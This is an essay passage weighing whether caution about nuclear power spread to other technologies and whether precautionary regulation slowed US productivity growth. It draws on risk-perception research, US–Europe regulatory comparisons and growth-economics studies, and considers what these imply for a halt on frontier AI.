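### How much did the ratchet explain?

If regulation had raised the cost of a plant by 176% by the mid-1970s, as the 1980 estimate suggests, it multiplied the cost by 2.76. That leaves a factor of about 3.3 for everything else in the ninefold rise in overnight cost. On a logarithmic scale, 2.76 is a little under half of the rise. The rules that followed Three Mile Island must account for some of the remaining 3.3, so regulation of every kind could explain somewhat more than half. This is rough, because the periods don't match exactly and the calculation relies mostly on a single old estimate.

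The ratchet explains less of the rise in nuclear power's cost than regulation as a whole does. In Calvert Cliffs, a court applied an act of Congress, and the AEC's fear of blame played no part. The earthquake rules corrected a mistake. The ratchet accounts only for rules that an agency added because it would be blamed for an accident but not for the expense, and kept after they were no longer worth it. Such rules surely existed, but no study has separated them from the rest. A quarter to a half of the rise in cost seems a fair guess for their share.

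The claim that rules seldom loosen has better support. The NRC once tried to exempt materials so weakly radioactive that nobody would receive more than 1 millirem a year from them. Critics said companies would put dangerous waste in public dumps, and people at the hearings demanded that the commissioners resign or face criminal charges. Five states banned such waste from their landfills, and the NRC suspended the policy. Public opposition stopped the agency from relaxing the rule, so replacing its officials or changing their incentives would not have been enough.

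Much of the damage in the 1970s also occurred because nuclear plants were built on site over many years, by up to 5,000 workers who had to stop or start again whenever a requirement changed. Cautious regulation can also harm a new drug or a piece of software, but few technologies become unaffordable so easily when the rules change halfway through.

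## Did caution about nuclear power spread to other technologies?

Even if a regulatory ratchet helped make nuclear power unaffordable, that caution did not necessarily spread to other industries. The NRC has no authority over drugs or aircraft, so caution would have had to spread in some other way, and four are plausible. People might see a nuclear accident as a sign that technology in general is out of control. A scare might reinforce itself until it extended to neighbouring fields. Legislators might copy a strict law. Campaigners and officials who had dealt with reactors might look for something else to stop.

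### Accidents as signals

The idea that an accident can harm unrelated technologies comes from research on how people perceive risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that an accident's wider effects depend partly on what people think it means for the future. A train crash can kill many people without disturbing anyone beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar. But a small accident in a reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody really understands the system.

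Slovic also helped build this idea into a general model, which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) published as *The Social Amplification of Risk*. In the model, news of an accident passes through scientists, agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each drops some details, interprets the rest, and passes on a version that may be more or less alarming than the one they heard. People then protest, stop buying a product or demand new rules, and others react to that. Kasperson and colleagues compare the effects to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, which reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, and in extreme cases the rest of the industry or other fields with similar problems. Their list of possible effects includes lasting hostility to technology and lower public acceptance of other technologies.

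In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted until worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25%. The scare hurt producers who had done nothing wrong, but they made the same cheese, and nothing in the example suggests that people stopped eating other kinds, such as Camembert.

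The claim that the Three Mile Island accident turned people against chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering is an informed conjecture rather than a finding. Kasperson and colleagues cite a study of the accident's large costs to the nuclear industry, but they offer no survey or citation for their suggestion that it "may even" have increased public concern about these other technologies. Slovic had made the same suggestion in 1987, in almost the same words and also without data. A year after the Fukushima accident, Kasperson (2012) was still writing that ripples "may even" affect unrelated technologies.

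An early test of the model, similarly titled *Social amplification of risk*, used a database of 128 hazard events. It found that public reactions substantially shape the social and economic damage an event causes, and that the amount of amplification depends systematically on the characteristics of the risk and the event. This supports the view that an accident can cause damage far beyond its physical harm. It doesn't show that this damage extends to other technologies, and if anything it suggests that people distinguish between hazards.

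The model is also hard to refute, because it covers indifference as well as alarm. Kasperson and colleagues point out that the public pays little attention to radon in houses, smoking or driving without a seat belt, and they call this "attenuation". The model can therefore explain the spread of fear from reactors to chemicals as amplification, and the absence of any spread as attenuation. They acknowledged this limitation, calling their framework "fledgling" and saying that only time would tell whether it could predict anything.

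The history does not fit their conjecture well either. The chemical industry had its own scandal before Three Mile Island. Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, was in the national news by August 1978, seven months before the accident. US agencies became less strict about genetic engineering after the accident, though the public may have become more nervous about it. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on gene-splicing research in stages from 1979, and the FDA approved human insulin, the first medicine made by the technique, in 1982.

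### How a scare feeds on itself

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a more detailed mechanism. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein argue that this habit becomes much more powerful when people also influence each other. For example, somebody says that a chemical is dangerous. Some people who know nothing about it assume that the speaker does, and repeat the claim. Others doubt it but keep quiet because they don't want to look callous. As more people repeat the claim, it becomes easier to recall and so seems more likely to be true, which leads even more people to repeat it.

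They imagine a resident of Love Canal who at first thinks the press is exaggerating. Many of her neighbours and some newspapers agree. As the weeks pass, she meets fewer people who will say so and reads fewer sceptical articles. She starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious, and finally she joins the others, which makes it harder for the remaining doubters to hold out.

A cascade like this can depend on tiny differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten neighbours will each complain only after a certain number of others have. If those thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first neighbour complains unprompted, the second follows, and soon all ten are complaining. If the second neighbour instead needs two others to complain first, nobody joins the first, even though opinions on the street have barely changed. A scare about reactors could therefore spread across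 a country while a similar scare about another technology did not, and it would be very hard to predict which fields would follow.

Kuran and Sunstein also describe people who start cascades on purpose, whom they call availability entrepreneurs. These entrepreneurs like to compare a new danger with an old one. Environmentalists warn that a working reactor could become "another Three Mile Island", or call a toxic spill "a new Love Canal". Other comparisons link different kinds of hazard. Commentators compared Love Canal with the Vietnam War because the dump contained dioxin, as did Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces had sprayed in Vietnam.

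Fear can apparently spread between fields that share a vivid detail. For nuclear power, the obvious detail is radiation, or simply the word "nuclear". In the 1980s, doctors renamed nuclear magnetic resonance imaging "magnetic resonance imaging", partly because the old name frightened patients. This is a rare case in which anxiety about nuclear technology clearly spread to something unrelated. Hospitals dealt with it easily by dropping the word, and they bought the scanners.

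Cascades can lead to less regulation as well as more. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the American anti-tax movement and the worldwide turn towards market-friendly policies. Kasperson and colleagues note that repeated stories about one risk draw people's attention away from other concerns, so a long fight about reactors might leave people with less energy for a fight about pesticides.

There is also a logical limit on how widely precaution can apply. Sunstein (2005) argued in *Precautions against What?* that nobody can be precautionary about everything, because every precaution creates its own risks. A country that closes its reactors may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because some dangers come to mind more easily than others, so on this view people will always apply precaution unevenly.

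This does not entirely rule out the spread of caution. Officials could be suspicious of anything new and relaxed about anything familiar, and few people would notice the contradiction. The political scientist David Vogel provides some support for this in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2003). He found that strict policies fall more often on new products than on existing ones, partly because voters can see what they would lose if something they already use were restricted. But a bias against new things could exist even if nuclear power did not contribute to it.

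### Copied laws and new targets

Legislators copy each other. Vogel reports that the European Community based its 1979 law on new chemicals largely on an American law of 1976. It adopted environmental impact assessments in 1985, 16 years after Congress did, and its debates about car exhausts used the American standards of 1983 as a reference point. In each case, though, the European rules covered the same subject as the American ones. Governments also copy procedures that restrain regulators. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, note that from the 1970s American presidents required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules, and that the European Union (EU) began to do something similar in 2001.

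Drug safety law is a better example of rules spreading from one field to others. In 1938, Congress required drug companies to show that a medicine was safe before they sold it. It extended the idea to food additives in 1958, pesticides in 1972 and new chemicals in 1976. This spread of what looks like the strong precautionary principle began with medicines, nearly twenty years before the first American commercial reactor. The requirement also weakened as it spread. Under the 1976 law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but could go ahead if the agency did not object in time.

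Officials don't need to copy a law if the one they have is broad enough. Vogel describes how the EPA used the 1976 chemicals law to act against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, in aerosol sprays. The decision affected almost $3 billion worth of household products, while scientists were still unsure how serious the damage was. The law didn't mention the ozone layer, but it applied to CFCs because they are chemicals. The Atomic Energy Act is much narrower. It gives the NRC power over nuclear materials and the plants that use them, so the NRC could not have used it to regulate a pesticide.

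Campaign groups can move from one issue to another. Greenpeace began in 1971 with a voyage to protest against an American nuclear test in Alaska, started campaigning against whaling in 1975, and was opposing genetically modified crops by the late 1990s. The Union of Concerned Scientists, whose criticism led to the hearings on emergency cooling in reactors, had started in 1969 with a broader concern about the military uses of science. According to Kuran and Sunstein, a successful campaign can also prepare the next one. A group gives information to members of Congress, who hold hearings that journalists cover. Citizens write letters, and Congress passes a law that gives the group new opportunities to cause an uproar.

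A victory over one technology is probably most likely to hurt another through campaign groups, because their staff, donors and lawyers are already in place. But nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and a campaign against one technology could either increase or reduce opposition to others. A group that wins can move its people to a new campaign, while a group in a long fight over reactors has to keep them there. Greenpeace might also have opposed modified crops even if it had never campaigned against nuclear power. Its members objected to both for similar reasons, so their outlook may have led to both campaigns.

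### What came first

If caution spread from nuclear power, restraint on other technologies should mostly have come afterwards. Much of it came before:

| Year | Restraint in the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Companies must show that new drugs are safe | A poisonous medicine killed about 100 people |
| 1962 | Companies must also show that new drugs work | Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects |
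| 1970 | Federal agencies must review the environmental effects of major decisions | General concern about pollution |
| March 1971 | Congress stops paying for a supersonic airliner | Cost, sonic booms and damage to the upper atmosphere |
| July 1971 | A court applies environmental review fully to reactors | The Calvert Cliffs lawsuit |
| 1976 | Companies must notify the EPA of new chemicals | Industrial chemicals in food, water and workplaces |
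| 1979 | The NRC suspends reactor licensing | Three Mile Island |

The early rules were strict enough to have practical effects. Vogel cites a study of 14 important new drugs by the US government's auditors, which found that 13 were available in Europe years before the FDA approved them. The vote on the supersonic airliner was a milder restraint, since Congress withdrew a subsidy but did not ban building the aircraft. France and Britain kept funding theirs, the Concorde.

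Environmental review is the clearest counterexample to the idea that caution spread from nuclear power to other technologies, because it began in general law and was then applied to nuclear licensing. It was part of a broad change in American politics that started elsewhere and affected nuclear power along with other fields.

The chemicals law of 1976 is the only major item in the table that could have resulted from caution about reactors, since it came after reactor costs began to rise and after the hearings on emergency cooling. But President Nixon's environmental advisers had already proposed it in 1971, and Congress took five years to pass it. The Three Mile Island accident didn't happen until 1979, so it can't explain the law.

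Fear of nuclear weapons provides better evidence of spread than anything that followed Three Mile Island. In the 1950s, open-air tests scattered radioactive fallout over much of the world, and scientists found traces of it in milk and in children's teeth. When Rachel Carson attacked the overuse of pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), she compared them with fallout, as another invisible poison that builds up in the body. The comparison may well have helped to turn Americans against pesticides. But the fear spread very unevenly. While Carson's readers were worrying about pesticides, American utilities were ordering reactors in record numbers, and few people objected. If fear of the bomb spread to pesticides several years before it did much harm to nuclear power, the similarity between two technologies is a poor guide to whether fear will spread from one to the other.

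Comparing countries doesn't suggest that caution spread either. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, a larger share than any other country, yet it wrote the precautionary principle into its constitution in 2005 and in 2011 became the first country to ban hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas. The United States, where nuclear construction had almost stopped, led the world in fracturing and accepted genetically modified crops much more readily than France did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if caution about nuclear power had spread to other technologies, though two countries don't settle the matter.

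France had other reasons to be cautious. Vogel describes how French officials delayed approving an American test for HIV in donated blood to benefit a French institute. More than 1,000 haemophiliacs died after receiving contaminated blood, and courts sent three senior medical officials to prison. France was also slow to restrict asbestos, which the French government estimated was killing about 2,000 people a year. After these failures, people had little reason to believe officials who said a new product was safe.

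### Vogel's transatlantic shift

Vogel thinks caution rises and falls across many kinds of risk together. In a summary of his book *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) for The Regulatory Review, he writes that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe's have generally been stricter since. Before 1990, the United States had tougher rules on pesticides, car exhausts, new drugs and ozone-depleting gases, while Europe was later tougher on hormones in beef, antibiotics in animal feed, industrial chemicals, and hazardous metals in electronic goods.

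He gives three related reasons. Alarms about new risks became louder and more frequent in Europe, while Americans grew more satisfied with the rules they had. Republicans turned against environmental regulation, but European conservatives often kept supporting it. American courts and agencies began to demand more evidence of harm before approving a rule, while the EU adopted the precautionary principle.

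All of these would affect many technologies at once, so Vogel's account is mostly one of common causes. It also counts against the idea that nuclear power taught Americans a lasting habit of caution. If restraint on reactors had maintained such a habit, the habit should have lasted as long as the restraint did. But American utilities started almost no new reactors in the two decades after 1990, and on Vogel's account the country became less precautionary about other things in that period, at least compared with Europe. The Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes summaries of academic research, calls the clean-air amendments of 1990 the last major environmental laws that Congress passed. That is no longer quite true, because Congress strengthened the chemicals law in 2016, but that was 26 years later.

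Vogel does describe one good example of fear moving between technologies. For years, the British government insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef. In 1996 it announced that ten people had a fatal brain disease, probably from eating beef. Between 1996 and 1998, the share of the British public strongly opposed to genetically modified food rose from 29% to 40%. Modified soybeans were arriving in Europe at the same time, and an official at Monsanto, which developed them, blamed the beef scandal for anxiety about them. Opposition would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because newspapers were starting to write about modified food. But the connection makes sense, because the government that was reassuring people about modified food had been wrong about beef.

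In this example, the British became warier because officials had regulated too little, not because they had halted beef production as a precaution. Similarly, a disaster or a false reassurance alarmed people in the cases of Three Mile Island, Love Canal and the French blood scandal. The argument against a long halt depends instead on one act of restraint causing another.

A ban can frighten people too, because many will assume that the government had a good reason for it. That fits Kuran and Sunstein's account, in which people form beliefs by watching what others do. But there is better evidence that accidents spread fear than that bans do. If accidents matter more, a disaster caused by AI would probably spread precaution more than a halt would. A halt that prevented such a disaster might then leave other technologies less regulated than they would otherwise be.

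### One hundred risks

Vogel chose his examples, so they might not be typical. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* by drawing risks at random. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 publications, then removed duplicates and entries that applied only to other regions, which left 2,878 risks. The lists covered almost anything a person might worry about.

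They then picked 100 risks at random, and two of them independently compared the American and European rules on each one for every year from 1970 to 2004. A risk scored +1 in a year when Europe had the stricter rules, −1 when the United States did, and 0 when the rules were equally strict or impossible to rank. In a second version, they gave less weight to scores they were unsure about.

Averaged over all the risks and years, the score was −0.02, or +0.04 in the weighted version. Neither figure differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The patterns for individual risks were mixed:

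| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Went back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the researchers found no rules. Of the 35 risks that moved in one direction, 21 moved towards Europe, as Vogel would expect. But a fair coin tossed 35 times would give a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The overall change between the early 1970s and the early 2000s was small, equivalent to three to six risks in every hundred switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

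Hammitt and colleagues concluded that neither Europe nor the United States has a general style of regulation, and that each is cautious about particular risks. Several of them developed this argument with detailed case studies in a book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). Europe had become more cautious about modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change. The United States had become more cautious about smoking, fine particles in the air, terrorism, and mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), who summarised the book for the Jacques Delors Institute, a European think tank, write that claims that Europe is more precautionary rest largely on stereotypes.

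Vogel answered that he was interested in important risks caused by business, and that a random sample gives trivial risks as much weight as serious ones. Wiener and colleagues replied that business at least partly caused about 80 of their 100 risks, and that only five of those showed the complete reversal Vogel describes, from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. They added that smoking and fine particles kill more people than any other risk in either book, and that the United States had become stricter about both.

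Their reply is a little unfair to Vogel. A complete reversal is the most demanding version of his claim, and their own data include 16 other risks for which relative strictness shifted part of the way towards Europe. Deaths are also only one measure of importance. Someone worried about innovation would care more about rules on chemicals and biotechnology, where Europe did become stricter, than about rules on cigarettes. But they are right that a few famous cases cannot show that a whole society has changed its attitude to risk. People who cite nuclear power, supersonic aircraft and modified crops as proof of a general habit of caution make the same mistake.

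If Three Mile Island had made Americans cautious about everything, American rules should have become stricter than European ones across many kinds of risk after 1979. The unweighted scores for the 100 risks moved slightly in that direction during the 1980s, which surprised the researchers because President Reagan favored less regulation. But the change between 1970 and 1989 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Old European rules were also harder to find than old American ones, which could make the United States look stricter in the early years than it was.

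The study compares two places, so it would miss a rise in caution in both, and Three Mile Island was frightening news in Europe too. It also covers only laws as written, not how strictly officials enforced them. Many of the 100 risks have little to do with new technology. They include 17 occupational risks and 8 from recreation, but only 3 from producing energy.

A limited spread could also go undetected in a sample this small. Suppose nuclear caution had made American rules stricter than European ones for five of the 100 risks, and the two would otherwise have been equally strict. The average score would have fallen by 0.05, which is less than its standard error of about 0.06. If those five risks had included gene therapy and a new class of medicines, the loss could have been large. The study is good evidence against a general habit of prohibition, but it does not rule out spread to a few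 closely related fields.

### Bits and atoms

Computing is the best-known example of a technology that escaped precautionary regulation. The investor Peter Thiel has long argued, in talks and interviews, that progress since about 1970 has been fast in the world of bits and slow in the world of atoms, which includes energy, transport and medicine. He thinks a large part of the reason is that governments regulated atoms heavily and mostly left bits alone. This difference in regulation is evidence about how far caution spread, though people seldom use it that way. Whether regulation slowed the physical industries is a separate question about economic growth.

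While regulators were tightening the rules on reactors, drugs and aircraft, anyone could write and sell a program without an agency's permission. The US government later adopted this hands-off approach deliberately. In 1996, Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and in 1997 the Clinton administration, in a policy on electronic commerce, told officials to let private companies lead and to avoid unnecessary restrictions. If caution about nuclear power had created a general habit of demanding proof of safety, that habit did not extend to software, one of the most important new technologies of the next forty years.

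Software has contributed to deaths, but regulation followed its dangerous uses and did not spread to computing as a whole. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died, and programming errors were among the causes. The case had the features that Kasperson and colleagues would expect to spread concern well beyond the accidents themselves, including radiation, a mysterious fault, and a manufacturer that insisted the machine was safe. The FDA paid more attention to software in medical devices afterwards, but nobody proposed licensing office software such as word processors. Aviation regulators likewise check the software that flies an airliner but not the software that sells tickets.

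Thiel's contrast is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that precaution spreads readily. If rules held back atoms while bits flourished, the restraint must have failed to spread to bits for decades. A defender of the spread argument could reply that reactors, aircraft, drugs and chemicals are all physical products that can injure people directly, so caution might spread easily among them without reaching software. The dates and the 100 risks give only weak support for easy spread even among physical products, but they do not rule it out.

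Computing escaped the caution applied to nuclear power, but the divide between digital and physical technologies would offer less protection from a halt on AI, because AI is itself digital. A long halt would require governments to stop people from running certain computations before anyone had been hurt, which they have rarely done. If caution spreads most easily between similar technologies, a halt on frontier AI would be most likely to affect other kinds of software and the chips that run them. Nuclear power's failure to hold back computing is little evidence that these would be spared.

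## Is precautionary regulation a cause of slower technological progress?

American productivity growth slowed sharply around 1973, while Congress, courts and agencies were tightening the rules on reactors, chemicals and pollution. People who think precautionary regulation harms the whole economy, not just the industries it covers, rely heavily on this timing.

### The size of the slowdown

The usual measure of the slowdown is total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *MFP, output, and combined inputs*, which uses an older abbreviation for the same measure, gives these averages for American private business outside farming:

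| Period | Growth in total factor productivity, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 1.7 |
| 1960–73 | 2.0 |
| 1973–81 | 0.0 |
| 1981–97 | 0.7 |
| 1997–2005 | 1.7 |
| 2005–18 | 0.4 |

The output businesses got from the same labour and capital grew by about 1.9% a year on average before 1973 and about 0.7% a year from then until 2018. If growth had continued at the earlier rate, that output would have been about 70% higher in 2018.

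But the postwar rate was unusually high. *The Decline in Productivity Growth*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston volume, gives older estimates of productivity growth: 0.3% a year from 1800 to 1890, 1.7% from 1890 to 1919, and 2.4% from 1948 to 1973. Although the figures for the early nineteenth century are rough, growth was slow when the federal government regulated almost no products, so light regulation alone is not enough to produce fast progress.

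Total factor productivity has grown somewhat faster in recent years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts its growth at 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019. Growth was 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Output per hour of work grew faster, by 2.2% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, and they have been spending heavily on AI.

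Total factor productivity can also rise because firms are working their staff and machines harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* index tries to remove this effect. Over the year to mid-2026, productivity rose 1.1% before the adjustment and fell 0.4% after it. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses data through 2025 to estimate the chance that the US had entered a period of fast growth. The estimate is 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity. The paper notes that the signals were just as mixed in the mid-1990s, shortly before a boom.

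### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economist Robert Gordon has the best-known explanation for the slowdown that doesn't involve regulation. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculates that total factor productivity grew only about a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970. He thinks the earlier period was special because it put electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing to use, and most of these gains, such as replacing wells with piped water, could happen only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the jet, but airliners have flown at about the same speed since 1958.

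The US government banned supersonic passenger flights over American land in 1973, so regulation may have been part of what limited speed. But Concorde could still fly the Atlantic, one of the best routes in the world for it, and it never came close to recovering its development costs.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked at the inputs to progress in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as follows:

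research productivity = growth rate of total factor productivity ÷ effective number of researchers

Since the 1930s, the effective number of American researchers has risen by a factor of 23, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Growth is the product of the two, so it fell by a factor of only about 1.8. Most of the fall in research productivity comes from employing far more researchers without getting faster growth.

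This doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because anything that slows growth lowers the ratio, including rules that make chemists spend time on paperwork. Bloom and his co-authors' case studies are more useful. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s, and research productivity in chips fell by almost 7% a year. For new drugs it fell by about 3.5% a year. Every new drug needed FDA approval before sale, but faster chips didn't need any agency's approval. If precaution were the main reason for declining research productivity, the decline should have been steeper in drugs. The comparison is rough, since a count of new drugs and a doubling of transistors are very different outputs.

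Economists also dispute whether percentage growth is the right measure. Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity has historically risen by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If each researcher adds a fixed amount, research productivity as Bloom and his co-authors define it will fall even when ideas are no harder to find.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in science itself, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They assumed that a disruptive discovery makes earlier work obsolete, so people who cite it stop citing the work it was based on. Their index for each paper or patent is:

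CD = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A paper with a = 10, b = 4 and c = 6 scores 0.3. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. For patents, it fell by about 80–90% between 1980 and 2010.

Much of this decline may come from gaps in the records. Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that when a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Missing references are more common for old papers. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found that the patent data similarly left out citations to patents granted before 1976, and they attributed 88% of the reported decline for patents to this gap. Park and his co-authors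 have replied that a decline remains after they account for papers without references. But the original estimate of the decline's size is no longer reliable. The finding would not be good evidence against regulators anyway, since it covers fields such as theoretical physics, where research doesn't require safety permits.

### Hall's energy curve and Cowen's complacency

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has worked on nanotechnology, makes the most ambitious case against precaution in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He says the energy available to civilisation grew by about 7% a year for about three centuries. He attributes roughly three percentage points of this to population growth, two to more efficient machines and two to greater energy use per person. He calls the trend the Henry Adams curve, after the historian who noticed it, and says it flattened in the United States around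 1970.

Hall then looked at technologies that mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers had predicted. Those that needed little energy, such as pocket communicators, mostly arrived, while those that needed a lot, such as flying cars and cheap space travel, mostly did not. He blames regulators, lawsuits, the bureaucracy of government-funded science, and an environmental movement that he thinks came to regard using energy as wrong in itself. He doesn't think physics or cost explains the difference. His main example is nuclear power.

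He is right that American energy use per person stopped growing. It averaged about 12 kilowatts in 1973 and is less than 10 today. At 2% annual growth, it would now be over 30. But oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and expensive energy encourages people to insulate their houses and buy smaller cars. Energy use may therefore have stopped growing because the economy adapted to high prices. If restrictions on reactors had been the main obstacle, energy use should have kept growing as fast in France, which got most of its electricity from nuclear power by the late 1980s. But French energy use per person also grew much more slowly after 1973 than before.

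The direct savings from cheaper power would also have been modest. Americans spend about 2% of national income on electricity, so halving the price would give them a one-time gain of about 1%. Hall's argument depends on the new things people would have done with cheap energy. Some might have been very valuable, but nobody can observe them, so this part of his case is almost impossible to test.

Small aircraft support Hall's argument better. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Hall blames the decline on lawsuits after crashes. Lawsuits did add a lot to the price of a plane, though fuel prices, interest rates and a glut of used aircraft also hurt sales. But liability works in the opposite way to the strong precautionary principle, because it lets a company sell first and makes it pay later if somebody gets hurt. Lawsuits can therefore ruin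 an industry even if no official asks for proof of safety.

The economist Tyler Cowen's first book on the subject, *The Great Stagnation* (2011), is closer to Gordon's view than to Hall's, although readers sometimes group Cowen with Hall. In it, he says the United States had used up its "low-hanging fruit", such as free land, easy technological gains and bright children who had never been sent to school. In *The Complacent Class* (2017), he turns to culture and argues that Americans have become less willing to take risks. They move between states about half as often as they did in the decades after the war, start fewer businesses, and use planning rules to keep their neighbourhoods as they are.

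Cowen's examples show that habits changed, but not that the change slowed progress. Slow growth could instead have changed the habits, since people in a slow-growing economy have less reason to move and more reason to protect what they have. An ageing population would also move less and start fewer companies, even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed.

Politicians have made a simpler argument based on timing. *Entrepreneurship and the Decline of American Growth* (2022), by the Republican staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, notes that entrepreneurship and growth began to decline in the 1970s, around when new regulatory activity peaked. Many other things changed that decade, so economists have tried to measure the effect of regulation directly.

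### Counting pages

The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every federal rule in force, grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. In *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, Dawson and Seater (2013) measured regulation by the number of pages and related it, together with tax rates, to output and productivity over those years. They estimated that the rules added since 1949 had reduced annual economic growth by about two percentage points.

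It is hard to believe that regulation added since 1949 slowed economic growth by two percentage points a year. Over 56 years, that difference compounds to a factor of about three (e^(0.02 × 56) ≈ 3.1), so under the rules of 1949 the average American income in 2005 would have been around $130,000 instead of $44,000. No large country had an average income near $130,000 that year, however lightly it regulated.

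The estimate has also changed considerably. It was about one point in a 2008 draft, *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, and 1.4 points in *Regulation and Productivity Growth* (Dawson 2020), which added eleven years of data. The estimated effect on total factor productivity halved, from almost two points a year to one. In the original results, the damage from regulation lessened during the slowdown of the 1970s, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but in the new results it worsened.

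Such changes are a common sign of over-fitting, in which a flexible model fits chance patterns in its data. The original productivity equation had 23 parameters for 57 yearly observations. Dawson acknowledges this risk and trusts the newer, 15-parameter version more. But it still covers only one country, and anything else that changed alongside the page count could be the real cause. The Code also grew fastest in the early 1950s, when productivity was rising quickly.

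Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto used a better measure in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020). Their database, RegData, counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each rule affects. They followed 22 industries from 1977 to 2012 and fitted a model in which rules distort companies' decisions to invest in better products. They concluded that the build-up of rules since 1980 had cut economic growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, leaving the economy about a fifth smaller in 2012 than it would have been.

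The America First Policy Institute (2025), a conservative think tank, has projected this figure to 2035. But the figure depends on the model being right. Dawson and Seater also adapted their equation from an earlier model by Peretto, so the two results are not fully independent. And the figure covers only the effect of rules added after 1980, so it can't explain a slowdown that began in 1973.

Coffey and McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulation and Economic Growth*, estimate that British Columbia's growth rate rose by about 25% compared with other Canadian provinces, for example from 2% a year to 2.5%, after it introduced a limit on its stock of rules in 2001. Comparing provinces is a good way to exclude national trends, but the new provincial government also cut income tax by about a quarter that year. The province had also grown poorly for the previous decade, so some recovery was likely anyway.

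### Comparing industries and firms

The share of American business establishments that were new fell from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, and the rates at which businesses created and eliminated jobs fell too. If rules make an economy less dynamic, the industries that gained the most rules should have lost the most dynamism. Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested this in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (2018), using RegData for 75 industries between 1999 and 2013. They compared each industry with itself over time, after removing changes common to all industries in a given year.

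They found no sign that more regulation reduced the number of start-ups or job creation. The result held when they allowed for delayed effects, separated small firms from large ones, and counted rules on an industry's suppliers and customers. Tabarrok would probably have welcomed a different answer. In *Federal Regulation Is Not the Cause of Declining Dynamism* (2018), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he calls the theory that regulation reduces dynamism plausible and quotes the economist Michael Mandel, who compares rules to pebbles thrown into a stream, where one does nothing but a hundred can dam it.

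Their result is less decisive than the title of that post suggests. Given the margin of error around the main estimate for start-ups, a doubling of regulation could have lowered the start-up rate by about one point or raised it by almost two. Removing the changes common to all industries also removes any general rise in caution, which is what Hall and Cowen describe. The data exclude state and local rules, such as zoning. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?* also objects that RegData gives the same weight to an order to hang up a poster as to an order to fit a power station with equipment costing billions. The institute campaigns for deregulation, but the objection is fair, and it applies equally to the RegData studies that found large harms.

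An earlier study by Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey also found no effect. Larger budgets for regulators did not slow growth or job creation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (2013). But an agency's budget may not reflect the cost of its rules, since a small staff can impose an extremely expensive one.

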